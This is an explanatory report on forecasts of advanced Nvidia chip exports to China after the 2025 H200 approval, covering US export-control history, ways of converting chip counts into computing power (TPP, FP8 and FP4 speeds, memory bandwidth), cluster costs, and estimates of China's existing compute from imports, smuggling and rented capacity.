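# Forecasts of advanced AI chip exports to China and their effect on its computing power

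## What is being forecast, and why it became a question

A forecast of AI chip exports to China estimates how many advanced American-designed processors Chinese companies could acquire over some period, and how much computing power those processors would add to the country's supply. The United States has restricted such sales since October 2022, reasoning that leading AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power and that China cannot produce enough of it at home. In the second half of 2025, the Trump administration began to consider allowing China to buy far more powerful chips than the rules permitted, and on 8 December it approved one of them, the H200, designed by Nvidia. Several research groups estimated the scale of such sales. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the groups made different assumptions and partly because they did not all count the same thing.

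### Chips, clusters and their parts

Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor originally meant for drawing images in games. GPUs suit AI well because the central operations of an AI model reduce to multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU performs many of those multiplications in parallel, much more efficiently than an ordinary computer processor (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026).

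Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by running a huge body of data through the chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's request. Training usually depends most on processing speed, the number of calculations a chip can do each second, while inference more often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. But inference needs processing speed too. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, explains that a chip answering a query first processes the whole input, which takes a lot of calculation, and then produces the reply piece by piece, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth. A chip can therefore be poor for training and still quite good for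 inference, as is at least one of the chips Nvidia made for China.

No single chip is enough for a leading model, so companies network thousands of chips into clusters. The largest clusters have far more. According to IFP, the American company xAI had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s at its Colossus site in June 2025. Clustering also weakens any policy based only on how powerful each chip is, because a buyer who cannot get the best chip can buy more of a lesser one, provided its price is reasonable for its performance and the seller has enough of them. Using more chips adds networking and electricity costs, but the number of chips matters as much as their specification for the total computing power of a company or country.

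That number depends on three inputs. The processor die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast memory, stacked in layers beside the die, that supplies it with data. Advanced packaging joins dies and memory stacks into one working unit. A shortage of any of the three limits how many chips can be finished, and in China the scarcest is HBM. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that a weaker chip for China uses some of the same memory, silicon and packaging capacity as a top chip for an American customer. Whether selling a chip to China leaves another customer without one depends on whether manufacturers can expand output (elastic supply) or are already at their limit (inelastic supply).

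Five Nvidia chips recur in the forecasts. Those with names beginning with H are from the Hopper generation, and those beginning with B are from its successor, Blackwell. Details of the chips' parts come from the two IFP reports and, for the H20, from *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a history of the controls by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress.

| Chip | Main parts | Sales to China at the end of 2025 |
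|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | One processor die, five HBM stacks | Not allowed |
| H200 (2024) | One die, six stacks of faster HBM | Approved in December 2025, for approved customers |
| H20 (announced 2023) | A modified H100 with fewer processing cores | Allowed by Washington, opposed by Beijing |
| B300 (2025) | Two dies, eight stacks | Not allowed |
| B30A (proposed) | One die, four stacks | Refused in November 2025 |

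### Three years of controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that passed both of two thresholds. The first was for total processing performance, a measure that combines speed with the length of the numbers used in the calculation. The second was for the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, and was set at 600 gigabytes per second. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the aim was to make it hard for China to gather the enormous numbers of chips needed to develop and run advanced models.

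The rule restricted only chips that passed both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. It produced the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and kept selling to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. BIS closed this route in October 2023 with a test based on processing performance and on performance density (processing performance divided by die area). In *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described part of the new rule as aimed largely at chips like the A800 and H800.

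Nvidia responded with the H20. This time it cut the processing cores heavily but kept fast memory, so the chip was weak for training but useful for inference. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM sold on its own, which affected Chinese chipmakers more than it affected Nvidia.

The H20's status then changed several times within a year. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip in China. According to NVIDIA (2025), the company had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship a further $2.5 billion worth and took a charge of $4.5 billion for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*, reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the following quarter. In August BIS approved sales again, on terms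 that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20 and told companies to stop buying it.

Nvidia also had a stronger chip to offer China. On 11 August President Trump said that he might agree to the sale of a Blackwell chip with reduced performance, and suggested taking "30% to 50% off of it". Nvidia's B30A was a chip of this kind, with half the parts of the flagship B300 and, by the reported specifications, about half its performance. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers when the White House told other federal agencies that it would not permit the sale, according to a press report that Business Recorder (2025) carried on 7 November. The Standard's *Nvidia cannot sell its most advanced AI chip to China* reports that a White House spokeswoman had publicly said much the same that week, but qualified it with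 "at this time".

A month later the administration settled on the H200, a chip from the previous generation. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, reported that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" with a 25% surcharge for the US government, and that the same approach would apply to other American chipmakers. The H200 exceeded the existing performance threshold almost tenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that before the approval, the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best one Nvidia could export to China. The approval cut that gap to 3.54 times, the same as they calculate for the original 2022 thresholds, so for individual chips the decision undid the later tightening.

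### Allowed, ordered, shipped, installed

The announcement of 8 December did not specify how many chips could be sold. Four days later, in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued that the important decision was how many to allow. A few hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that received them but leave the United States far ahead, while several million could change the balance. The government could still control the number, because an export licence can state how many chips it covers and when it expires, and officials can revoke it.

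Phillips-Robins also had a precedent for doubting large numbers. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates chip deals totaling millions of processors. The first approvals came six months later and covered 35,000 chips. A forecast based on those promises would have been too high by a factor of roughly a hundred, at least for that year.

Four different counts are at issue here, and the discussion of exports often runs them together.

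**Chips allowed** is the maximum number that American rules and licences permit. In January 2026, for example, BIS tied the maximum for the H200 to the number of chips shipped for use in the United States. That limit does not directly show how many H200s Chinese companies will buy.

The number of **chips ordered** measures demand, which can far exceed supply. At the end of December 2025, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to sources quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). Nvidia had asked the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make more, but work was not due to begin until the second quarter of 2026.

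**Chips shipped** have left the seller but may not have reached a Chinese data centre, even if Nvidia has already booked the revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 without permission to enter mainland China.

**Chips installed** in mainland China are the ones that add to computing power there. Their number can be well below the number shipped, but it can also exceed the number legally sold, because smugglers bring in unlicensed chips. It excludes computing power that Chinese companies use remotely, for example by renting chips in a Malaysian data centre.

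The US government sets the first of these numbers, Chinese companies set the second, Nvidia and its suppliers have the most influence over the third, and the last depends heavily on the Chinese government. That dependence was clear even before the H200 was approved, when the US allowed sales of the H20 but Chinese regulators were telling companies not to buy it. IFP and McGuire both took that resistance to be mainly or possibly a bargaining tactic that would fade once better chips were on offer. This was a reasonable reading in late 2025, but forecasts that rely on it are partly forecasts of Chinese policy.

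### Stock and additions

A country's installed stock is all the computing power it has at a given date, including chips it bought years ago, while annual additions are what it gains in one year. IFP found that developers kept training leading models with a given generation of chips for about four years on average, so older purchases continue to count for some time.

The two measures can differ widely. IFP's October 2025 report put the existing American lead over China in AI supercomputing capacity at about 5 to 1. It estimated that the lead in chips produced during 2026 would be 31 to 1 with no exports or smuggling, and about 4 to 1 if China could buy B30As on a fairly conservative scale. The fall from 31 to 4 describes one year's production and does not mean that the overall American lead would shrink by the same proportion.

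A made-up example shows the difference between the ratio of computing power added in a year and the ratio of total computing power. Suppose the United States starts the year with 5 units and China with 1, and the United States then adds 6.2. If the ratio of additions is 31 to one, China adds 0.2 and ends the year behind by 11.2 to 1.2, or a little over nine to one. If it is four to one, China adds 1.55 and ends the year behind by 11.2 to 2.55, or about 4.4 to one. The ratio of additions falls nearly eightfold between the two cases, while the ratio of totals roughly halves. That is still a large effect, and it would grow if the sales continued for several years. The two ratios are easy to confuse. Phillips-Robins, for example, presents IFP's H200 estimates as changes in installed computing power, although IFP calculated them for chips made in 2026.

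Estimating the stock is a separate and fairly laborious task. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two methods: counting every chip China has obtained by any means, or working backwards from the computing power Chinese companies must be using to train and serve their models.

### The forecasters and the case for sales

IFP published the most detailed early scenarios, covering the B30A in October 2025 and the H200 on 7 December, shortly before the approval. McGuire, a former State Department official, published a projection for H200 exports later that month. The Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, two other American research organisations, also made estimates. The researcher Erich Grunewald published a probabilistic forecast covering all the routes by which China might acquire chips in 2026.

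Some of these forecasts work out the consequences of an assumption without predicting that it will come true. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and calculated what would follow. IFP likewise varied the share of chips that goes to China and the elasticity of supply without estimating how likely each combination is. Grunewald attached probabilities, so his forecast can be tested more directly against events.

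Most of these authors favour strict controls. IFP recommends restricting the B30A and similar chips, and McGuire argues in his subtitle that the controls should remain. This is a reason to examine their assumptions, though any particular assumption could lean either way. McGuire, for instance, used high-end estimates of Huawei's production to avoid exaggerating the effect of H200 sales, which works against his case. IFP's most striking result, a small Chinese lead in chips produced in 2026, depends on all American AI chip companies selling comparable chips, and IFP labels it the most aggressive case.

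On the other side, the most prominent advocate of sales was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported in August that he had long complained that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. According to Albergotti, some White House officials also thought the restrictions had more or less failed, given the quality of Chinese models and Huawei's progress in hardware, and that the collapse of H20 sales had helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the H200 decision, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

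This argument is mainly about who supplies the Chinese market, while the forecasts are about how much computing power China ends up with. Both depend on whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the total. IFP and McGuire argue that Huawei will sell everything it can make either way, because Chinese demand far exceeds its output. Phillips-Robins adds that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the American restrictions on AI chips, and that its government had already signalled that companies must keep buying from Huawei, using foreign chips to fill any remaining gap.

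## How chip counts are converted into computing power

A million H20s and a million B300s are very different amounts of computing power, so forecasters convert chips into a common unit before adding them up. They multiply the number of chips by the performance of one chip, then divide the total by the performance of a reference chip:

*equivalents = number of chips × performance per chip ÷ performance of the reference chip*

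The result is a figure such as "400,000 B300-equivalents". Choosing a measure of performance is harder than the arithmetic, because a new chip may be more than seven times as fast as an old one at one kind of calculation but less than twice as fast at moving data.

### Total processing performance

Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula for total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the American export rules, as

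*TPP = 2 × MAC × b*

where MAC is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can in theory complete each second, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula doubles it. Chipmakers usually count both operations in their advertised speeds, so IFP describes a shortcut: multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits. The speed has to be the "dense" one. Nvidia also publishes a higher "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only when at least half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, and the rules ignore it.

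The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (FP8). Multiplying that speed by the number of bits, 8, gives about 15,800. The chip runs about half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the product is about the same. If a chip's formats give different products, the rules use the highest, which matters for the newest chips.

| Chip | TPP | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
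|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 296 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | about 1,500 | 3.2 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1,979 | about 3.4 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1,979 | 4.8 |
| B30A (reported design) | 30,000 | 2,250–2,500 | 4.0 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 4,500–5,000 | 8.0 |

Most of these figures come from the two IFP reports or follow from comparisons in them. The B300's figure is a range because the chip's rated speed is slightly higher in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in 8-chip servers. This difference probably also explains why Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's TPP at 3.54 times the H200's, while the table implies 3.8 times.

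The US government refused exports of the B30A to China in November 2025 and approved exports of the H200 in December. How the two chips compare depends on the measure used. The B30A's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly twice the H200's, but its 8-bit speed is only 14% to 26% higher, and its memory is slower.

### One million H200s, three answers

| Measure | H200s needed to match one B300 | One million H200s equal |
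|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3.8 | about 260,000 B300s |
| 8-bit speed | 2.3–2.5 | 400,000–440,000 B300s |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 | about 600,000 B300s |

The 8-bit figure suits training and the stage of inference in which the chip reads the user's input, though it suits training only if developers use 8-bit or 16-bit formats. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses this figure. It defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a GB200, one of the first Blackwell chips, counts as 2.53 H100s.

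An H200 counts as one H100 on that scale because the two calculate at the same speed. But the H200 has about 40% more memory bandwidth and much more memory, and IFP cites an Nvidia figure of up to twice the H100's inference performance. Part of that gain comes from the larger memory, since some models nearly fill the H100's memory and so limit how many users it can serve at once.

Memory bandwidth is the better guide for generating the reply, because the chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory again for each piece of the reply. Old chips fall behind more slowly at this work because memory has improved more slowly than processing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

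TPP does not correspond to any particular workload. It works well for comparing chips that support the same number formats, such as the B30A and the B300, where every measure gives a ratio of two, but it can mislead when the chips are from different generations. Countries use chips for both training and inference, and IFP assumes that training takes half or more of the total. If China used half of its million H200s for training in FP8 and the other half for generating replies, they would do the work of roughly 500,000 B300s, nearly twice the 260,000 that TPP gives in the table.

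The choice of measure matters especially for the H20. A million H20s equal 150,000 H100s by TPP, but about 1.2 million by memory bandwidth. IFP notes that the H20 outperforms the banned H100 at inference. The H20's TPP is just below 2,400, one of the export-control thresholds, and those thresholds do not cover a finished chip's memory bandwidth. Converting H20s by TPP therefore makes even large sales appear to add little computing power, although a company that mainly runs trained models for users might prefer H20s to H100s.

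### The dispute over 4-bit arithmetic

Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can calculate with 4-bit numbers (FP4). Shorter numbers take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second, but they are much less precise. An FP4 number can take only fifteen values, from −6 to 6, according to *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own scaling factor. Huang, Chen and colleagues, who are researchers at Nvidia, compare this to moving a short ruler to wherever the numbers lie.

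On most chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed and leaves TPP unchanged. The B300 is different. It performs up to 15,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, three times its FP8 speed, so its TPP is 60,000 in FP4 and only 40,000 in FP8. The earlier B200 has the same FP8 speed and the same memory bandwidth, but its TPP is 40,000 in both formats. All of the B300's extra TPP comes from faster FP4 arithmetic, and a developer who does not use FP4 gets none of it. (These figures are easy to mix up. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the B200 an FP8 speed of 10,000 trillion, which is IFP's figure for FP4.)

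TPP counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation. If FP4 were just as good as FP8 for training, a B300 could do the work of 7.6 H200s, and a million H200s would equal only about 130,000 B300s. If FP4 were useless for training, the ratio would be at most 2.5. The TPP ratio of 3.8 lies between the two because of how the formula weights bits, and is not based on training results.

IFP therefore published two sets of results in December 2025. TPP had been adequate for its October report, which compared Blackwell chips with each other. For the H200, IFP used the B300's FP8 speed as its unit and calculated results first with no benefit from FP4, then with each B300 counting as three units. It applied the tripling to 70% of expected American production in 2026. Nvidia accounted for 63 percentage points of this, and the rest came from about half of Google's chips, which support a 4-bit format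 useful only for inference. Tripling 70% of production multiplies the American total by 2.4. Chinese chips gain nothing, so the American lead in chips produced in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling, rises from 21:1 to 49:1. IFP expected the true figure to fall between the two results.

### Did anyone train in FP4 in 2026?

When IFP wrote its report, it knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS stored most of its numbers in 4 bits, but its training mixed them with longer numbers and so ran at 8-bit speed. Earlier formats had also spread slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projected that FP8 might not become standard until around 2028. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), however, described FP8 training as "now widely adopted".

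FP4 training then advanced quickly, mostly at Nvidia. At the time of the IFP report, Nvidia's early research had used a model with 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2026 the company trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with 120 billion, and then *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion, on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). To measure the loss of accuracy, Nvidia copied Ultra at three points during training, continued each copy in 16-bit arithmetic, and compared the prediction errors. On average, the 4-bit version's error was less than 0.4% higher. Nvidia had kept the final 16 of Ultra's 108 layers, and several other sensitive parts, in longer formats throughout training.

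Those exceptions seem to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters entirely in FP4, and the training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. When they kept the last 15% of the network in 16-bit arithmetic, training ran to a trillion tokens with an error less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit run. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A laboratory therefore cannot learn much from a short trial, which is a good reason for caution before an expensive run.

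Actual speed gains are also smaller than those in the specifications. Huang and colleagues report that Nvidia trained a 405-billion-parameter model about 1.9 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. If a B300 achieved the same gain, it would match 4.8 H200s, and a million H200s would equal about 210,000 B300s.

DeepSeek used FP4 in a more limited way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company introduced 4-bit numbers after the main training run, for the parts that hold most of the model's parameters. This saves memory, but the calculations combine 4-bit with 8-bit numbers, and existing hardware, including Blackwell chips, runs these no faster than pure 8-bit calculations.

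There is little public evidence on whether the leading American laboratories train in FP4. Nvidia lists OpenAI among the companies training on Blackwell but does not name a number format. IFP noted that Google and Anthropic relied on chips that do not support 4-bit training. Epoch AI later reported that Anthropic also used Nvidia chips, and that Amazon's chips made up about half of its capacity at the end of 2025. No leading laboratory is publicly known to have trained a flagship model mainly in FP4 during 2026, but FP4 training works at large scale, so some may have done it without announcing it. For forecasts about 2026, the FP8 results are still the better starting point for training, though the case for them is weaker than when IFP published.

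FP4 has spread further in inference, where the loss of accuracy is usually small. In tests Nvidia published in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model solved 52.2% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark in both 16-bit and 4-bit form. Its score on command-line tasks fell from 24.4% in 16-bit form to 22.1% in 4-bit form. An H200 can also store a model in 4 bits and convert the numbers to 8 bits for the calculation, which halves the data it has to fetch for each token and so reduces Blackwell's advantage.

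The conversion slows the chips down. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that when a DeepSeek model ran on older AMD chips with no FP4 arithmetic, its speed depended on the time spent unpacking the 4-bit numbers and coordinating the work, as well as on memory bandwidth. Those chips are less suited to the job than the H200, so the H200 probably loses less speed.

### What equal computing power costs

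IFP also estimated that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s when both run in FP8. It published the inputs needed to reproduce this estimate.

An 8-chip B300 server performs 36,000 trillion FP8 operations per second and an H200 server 16,000 trillion, so the H200 cluster needs 2.25 times as many servers. The median rental price was $41.24 for the B300 server and $22.58 for the H200 server, and IFP assumes that purchase prices have the same proportion. The H200 servers then cost 1.23 times as much in total. Networking costs rise with the number of chips, to 2.25 times. Each H200 server uses less electricity, but there are more of them, so energy costs 1.52 times as much. In a typical cluster, according to Epoch AI data that IFP used, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. The weighted total is

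*0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45*

or 45% more, which IFP rounds to 50%. Slightly over half of the extra cost is networking. IFP's similar calculation for the B30A, which would need twice as many chips as the B300, gives a premium of 24%, rounded to 20%.

The estimate depends heavily on the use of FP8. If the B300 cluster could use its full FP4 speed, the H200 cluster would need 6.75 times as many servers to match it and would cost more than four times as much. IFP puts the H200's performance per dollar in that case at about a fifth of the B300's. At the rental prices used in that comparison, the H200 provides about 10% more memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

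Del Sozzo and colleagues used chip prices and TPP to find that the B300 offers 2.57 times the H200's performance per dollar. This ratio is higher than IFP's FP8 figure, largely because TPP counts the B300's FP4 performance.

IFP also made its calculation before the US government imposed a 25% charge on H200 sales. If Chinese buyers paid 25% more for their servers, the premium would rise from 45% to about 67%. A company with no legal access to B300s might well pay that, especially with state help, but the same budget would buy noticeably less computing power.

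### The claim of a thirtyfold advantage

Nvidia has marketed the GB200 as delivering 30 times the inference performance of the H200, which would make the H200 nearly worthless by comparison. IFP broke that figure down and removed three factors it considered irrelevant to most buyers.

Nvidia's comparison gave the GB200 a 30-fold advantage over the H200, but it ran the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. Running both in FP8 halves the advantage. Nvidia also chose to test quick replies from a large mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parts for each token. This task depends on fast connections among many chips, and NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection between chips, joins 72 chips in a GB200 system but only 8 H200s. In Nvidia's results, the H200's output dropped sharply as the cluster grew past 8, 16 and 32 chips, and IFP calculated that the three drops together reduced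 it by a factor of 3.5. Finally, Nvidia compared single chips although the H200 is cheaper, so IFP adjusted by a factor of 2.5 for price. Together, these adjustments divide the advantage by 17.5, leaving about 1.7.

IFP's adjustment for networking is the least well supported. It assumes that a buyer could join many more than 8 H200s through NVLink. Nvidia once marketed a system that linked 256 Hopper chips but no longer seems to sell it, and IFP only suggests that Chinese engineers might be able to recreate the capability. The FP4 adjustment has also become harder to justify as more companies have adopted the format for inference. Without the FP4 adjustment, the 1.7 becomes 3.4.

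IFP also found that the two chips perform about equally per dollar when large models reply slowly, but it based this on an Nvidia test run at 4 tokens per second. Industry experts told IFP that commercial services for such models typically run at 70 to more than 200 tokens per second. They estimated that at those speeds, without the larger NVLink network, the H200 is 2.5 to 5 times worse per dollar. This figure is more useful for a company offering a large chatbot or AI agent. The gap is much narrower for smaller models and for work that can wait, and none of the per-dollar comparisons comes near 30 times.

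### From specification to working cluster

All these conversions start from theoretical maximum speeds. Real clusters spend much of their time waiting for data, other chips or repairs. The share of the maximum speed that they achieve is called utilisation. Raising it from 40% to 55% has the same effect as buying 37.5% more chips. Comparing clusters by their theoretical maximum speeds is therefore fair only if their utilisation is similar.

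Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk replied by comparing two hypothetical countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents, one with about 1.55 million chips and the other with 7 million weaker ones. The second country has to send far more data between chips, which is slower than reading it from a chip's own memory. Eight B200s can read from their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes per second but exchange data with one another at only 14.4 terabytes per second. As a cluster grows, each added chip contributes less, and if the chips fall too far out of step, the training run can fail.

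IFP's assumption that networking costs grow in proportion to the number of chips is reasonable for H200s. An H200 cluster needs a little over twice as many chips as an equally powerful B300 cluster, and American companies have already trained leading models on very large Hopper clusters. The assumption is much weaker for H20s, since a cluster of them would need about 15 to 17 times as many chips as one of B300s.

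Huawei's chips fall furthest short of their specifications in actual use. According to IFP, their software is prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters. IFP also reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the Chinese government made the company work with Huawei. ChinaTalk rates the Ascend 910C slightly below the H20 for training, but it cites no measurement, and the rating is hard to reconcile with the 910C's specified speed, which is five times the H20's.

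IFP converts Huawei's chips by TPP, at about five 910Cs to one B300, so its figures for Chinese production probably overstate the computing power that users get from the chips. On paper, the 910C has 76% of the H100's processing speed and about 95% of its memory bandwidth, but DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found in early 2025 that it reached only about 60% of the H100's performance in inference.

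## China's computing power without new imports

To forecast the percentage by which exports would raise China's computing power, researchers need an estimate of what China would have without them. This baseline can be the stock of chips China had built up by the end of 2025, or the amount its own factories could add in 2026. Researchers have estimated both from company accounts, court cases and press reports, and made informed guesses where those sources lacked data.

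### Counting the chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It converted each chip to H100-equivalents based on its 8-bit speed.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
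| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The legal imports are the most certain part, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but the H20 calculates so slowly that all of them together equal only 224,000 H100s. About 116,000 H800s each count as one H100, and nearly 320,000 older A100s and A800s add 100,000 H100-equivalents. By memory bandwidth, the H20s alone would match about 1.8 million H100s, so the count understates how much inference China can do.

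Huawei accounts for 78% of the domestic total of 904,000 H100-equivalents, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had sold 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk based the conversion on the chips' specifications. Huawei's chips perform below their specifications in practice, so the total is probably too high.

ChinaTalk used Monte Carlo simulations to estimate the number of smuggled and rented chips. This method picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, repeats the process many thousands of times, and gives the spread of the totals. The results are only as accurate as the ranges. When news of one large smuggling case broke, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

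The low end of the overall range, 1.8 million, matches the sum of the four low ends, and the high end, 4.8 million, matches the sum of the four high ends. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90% range is narrower, very roughly 2.2 million to 4 million.

More than a third of the 2.8 million is outside China. The chips inside the country total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the figure to compare with exports that would also end up there. ChinaTalk did not count H200 orders still awaiting approval or subtract chips that had burned out.

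### Working backwards from use

A second ChinaTalk author estimated how many chips China's AI services and laboratories need. He put inference at 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Business customers were the largest category, at 50,000. He based that figure on OpenAI's disclosures about its own business customers, assuming that Chinese demand is about 40% of American demand. He allotted another 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the number he trusts least, and only about 1,000 to some 300 million casual users.

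Chips serving users are never all busy, so he assumed that 55% of their capacity is in use at any moment, which raises the number needed from 237,000 to 431,000. For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50% for underreporting, and extended the result to other laboratories and types of model, which gave 298 million H100-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so training needs about 128,000 chips.

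Inference and training together use 558,000 chips. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, since others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of about 2.8 million chips bought.

The two authors did not compare results until both had finished, but their close agreement proves very little. The last step multiplies everything before it by five, based on a 20% figure that comes from conversations and common estimates. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

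That step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 20% is meant to be the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes spare inference capacity and training clusters waiting between runs. About 270,000 chips are in use at a given moment, counting the 237,000 for inference and another 34,000 for training if the training hours are spread evenly over the year. Dividing 270,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published result.

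The two counts also cover different sets of chips. The supply-side total includes about a million rented chips, while the demand-side calculation scales up to all the chips China has bought. Companies that rent chips have good reason not to leave four in five of them unused.

A ChinaTalk reader raised a different problem. Chinese officials had said that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day. At the rate the demand-side count assumed for business use, about 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100, that would require 7.3 million H100-equivalents, far more than either count found. Many of those tokens may come from small models, which need much less computation, or the assumed rate may be too low. Either way, any estimate based on use could be off by this much, so the supply-side count is the better baseline.

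### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI blended two of its own estimates to get this figure.

Epoch AI based one estimate on indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, with two cases accounting for almost 90%. Epoch AI discounted this total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, with a central guess that a quarter of smuggling is detected. The median was 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, was 700,000.

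Epoch AI allowed for a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%, which changes the implied total eightfold. The market estimate narrows the range of totals somewhat, but a few very large sellers can dominate the result.

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power but 23% higher in number of chips (466,000 against 378,000). About half of the gap comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count, and the rest from its assuming a more powerful mix of chips. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s. Both groups drew on the same 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

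Using Epoch AI's figure instead of ChinaTalk's raises the stock inside China from 1.8 million to about 2 million. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the stock. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk was unsure how much of this computing power is usable in large clusters.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can legally rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, equivalent in computing power to about 38,000 H100s. Chinese customers have also reserved capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

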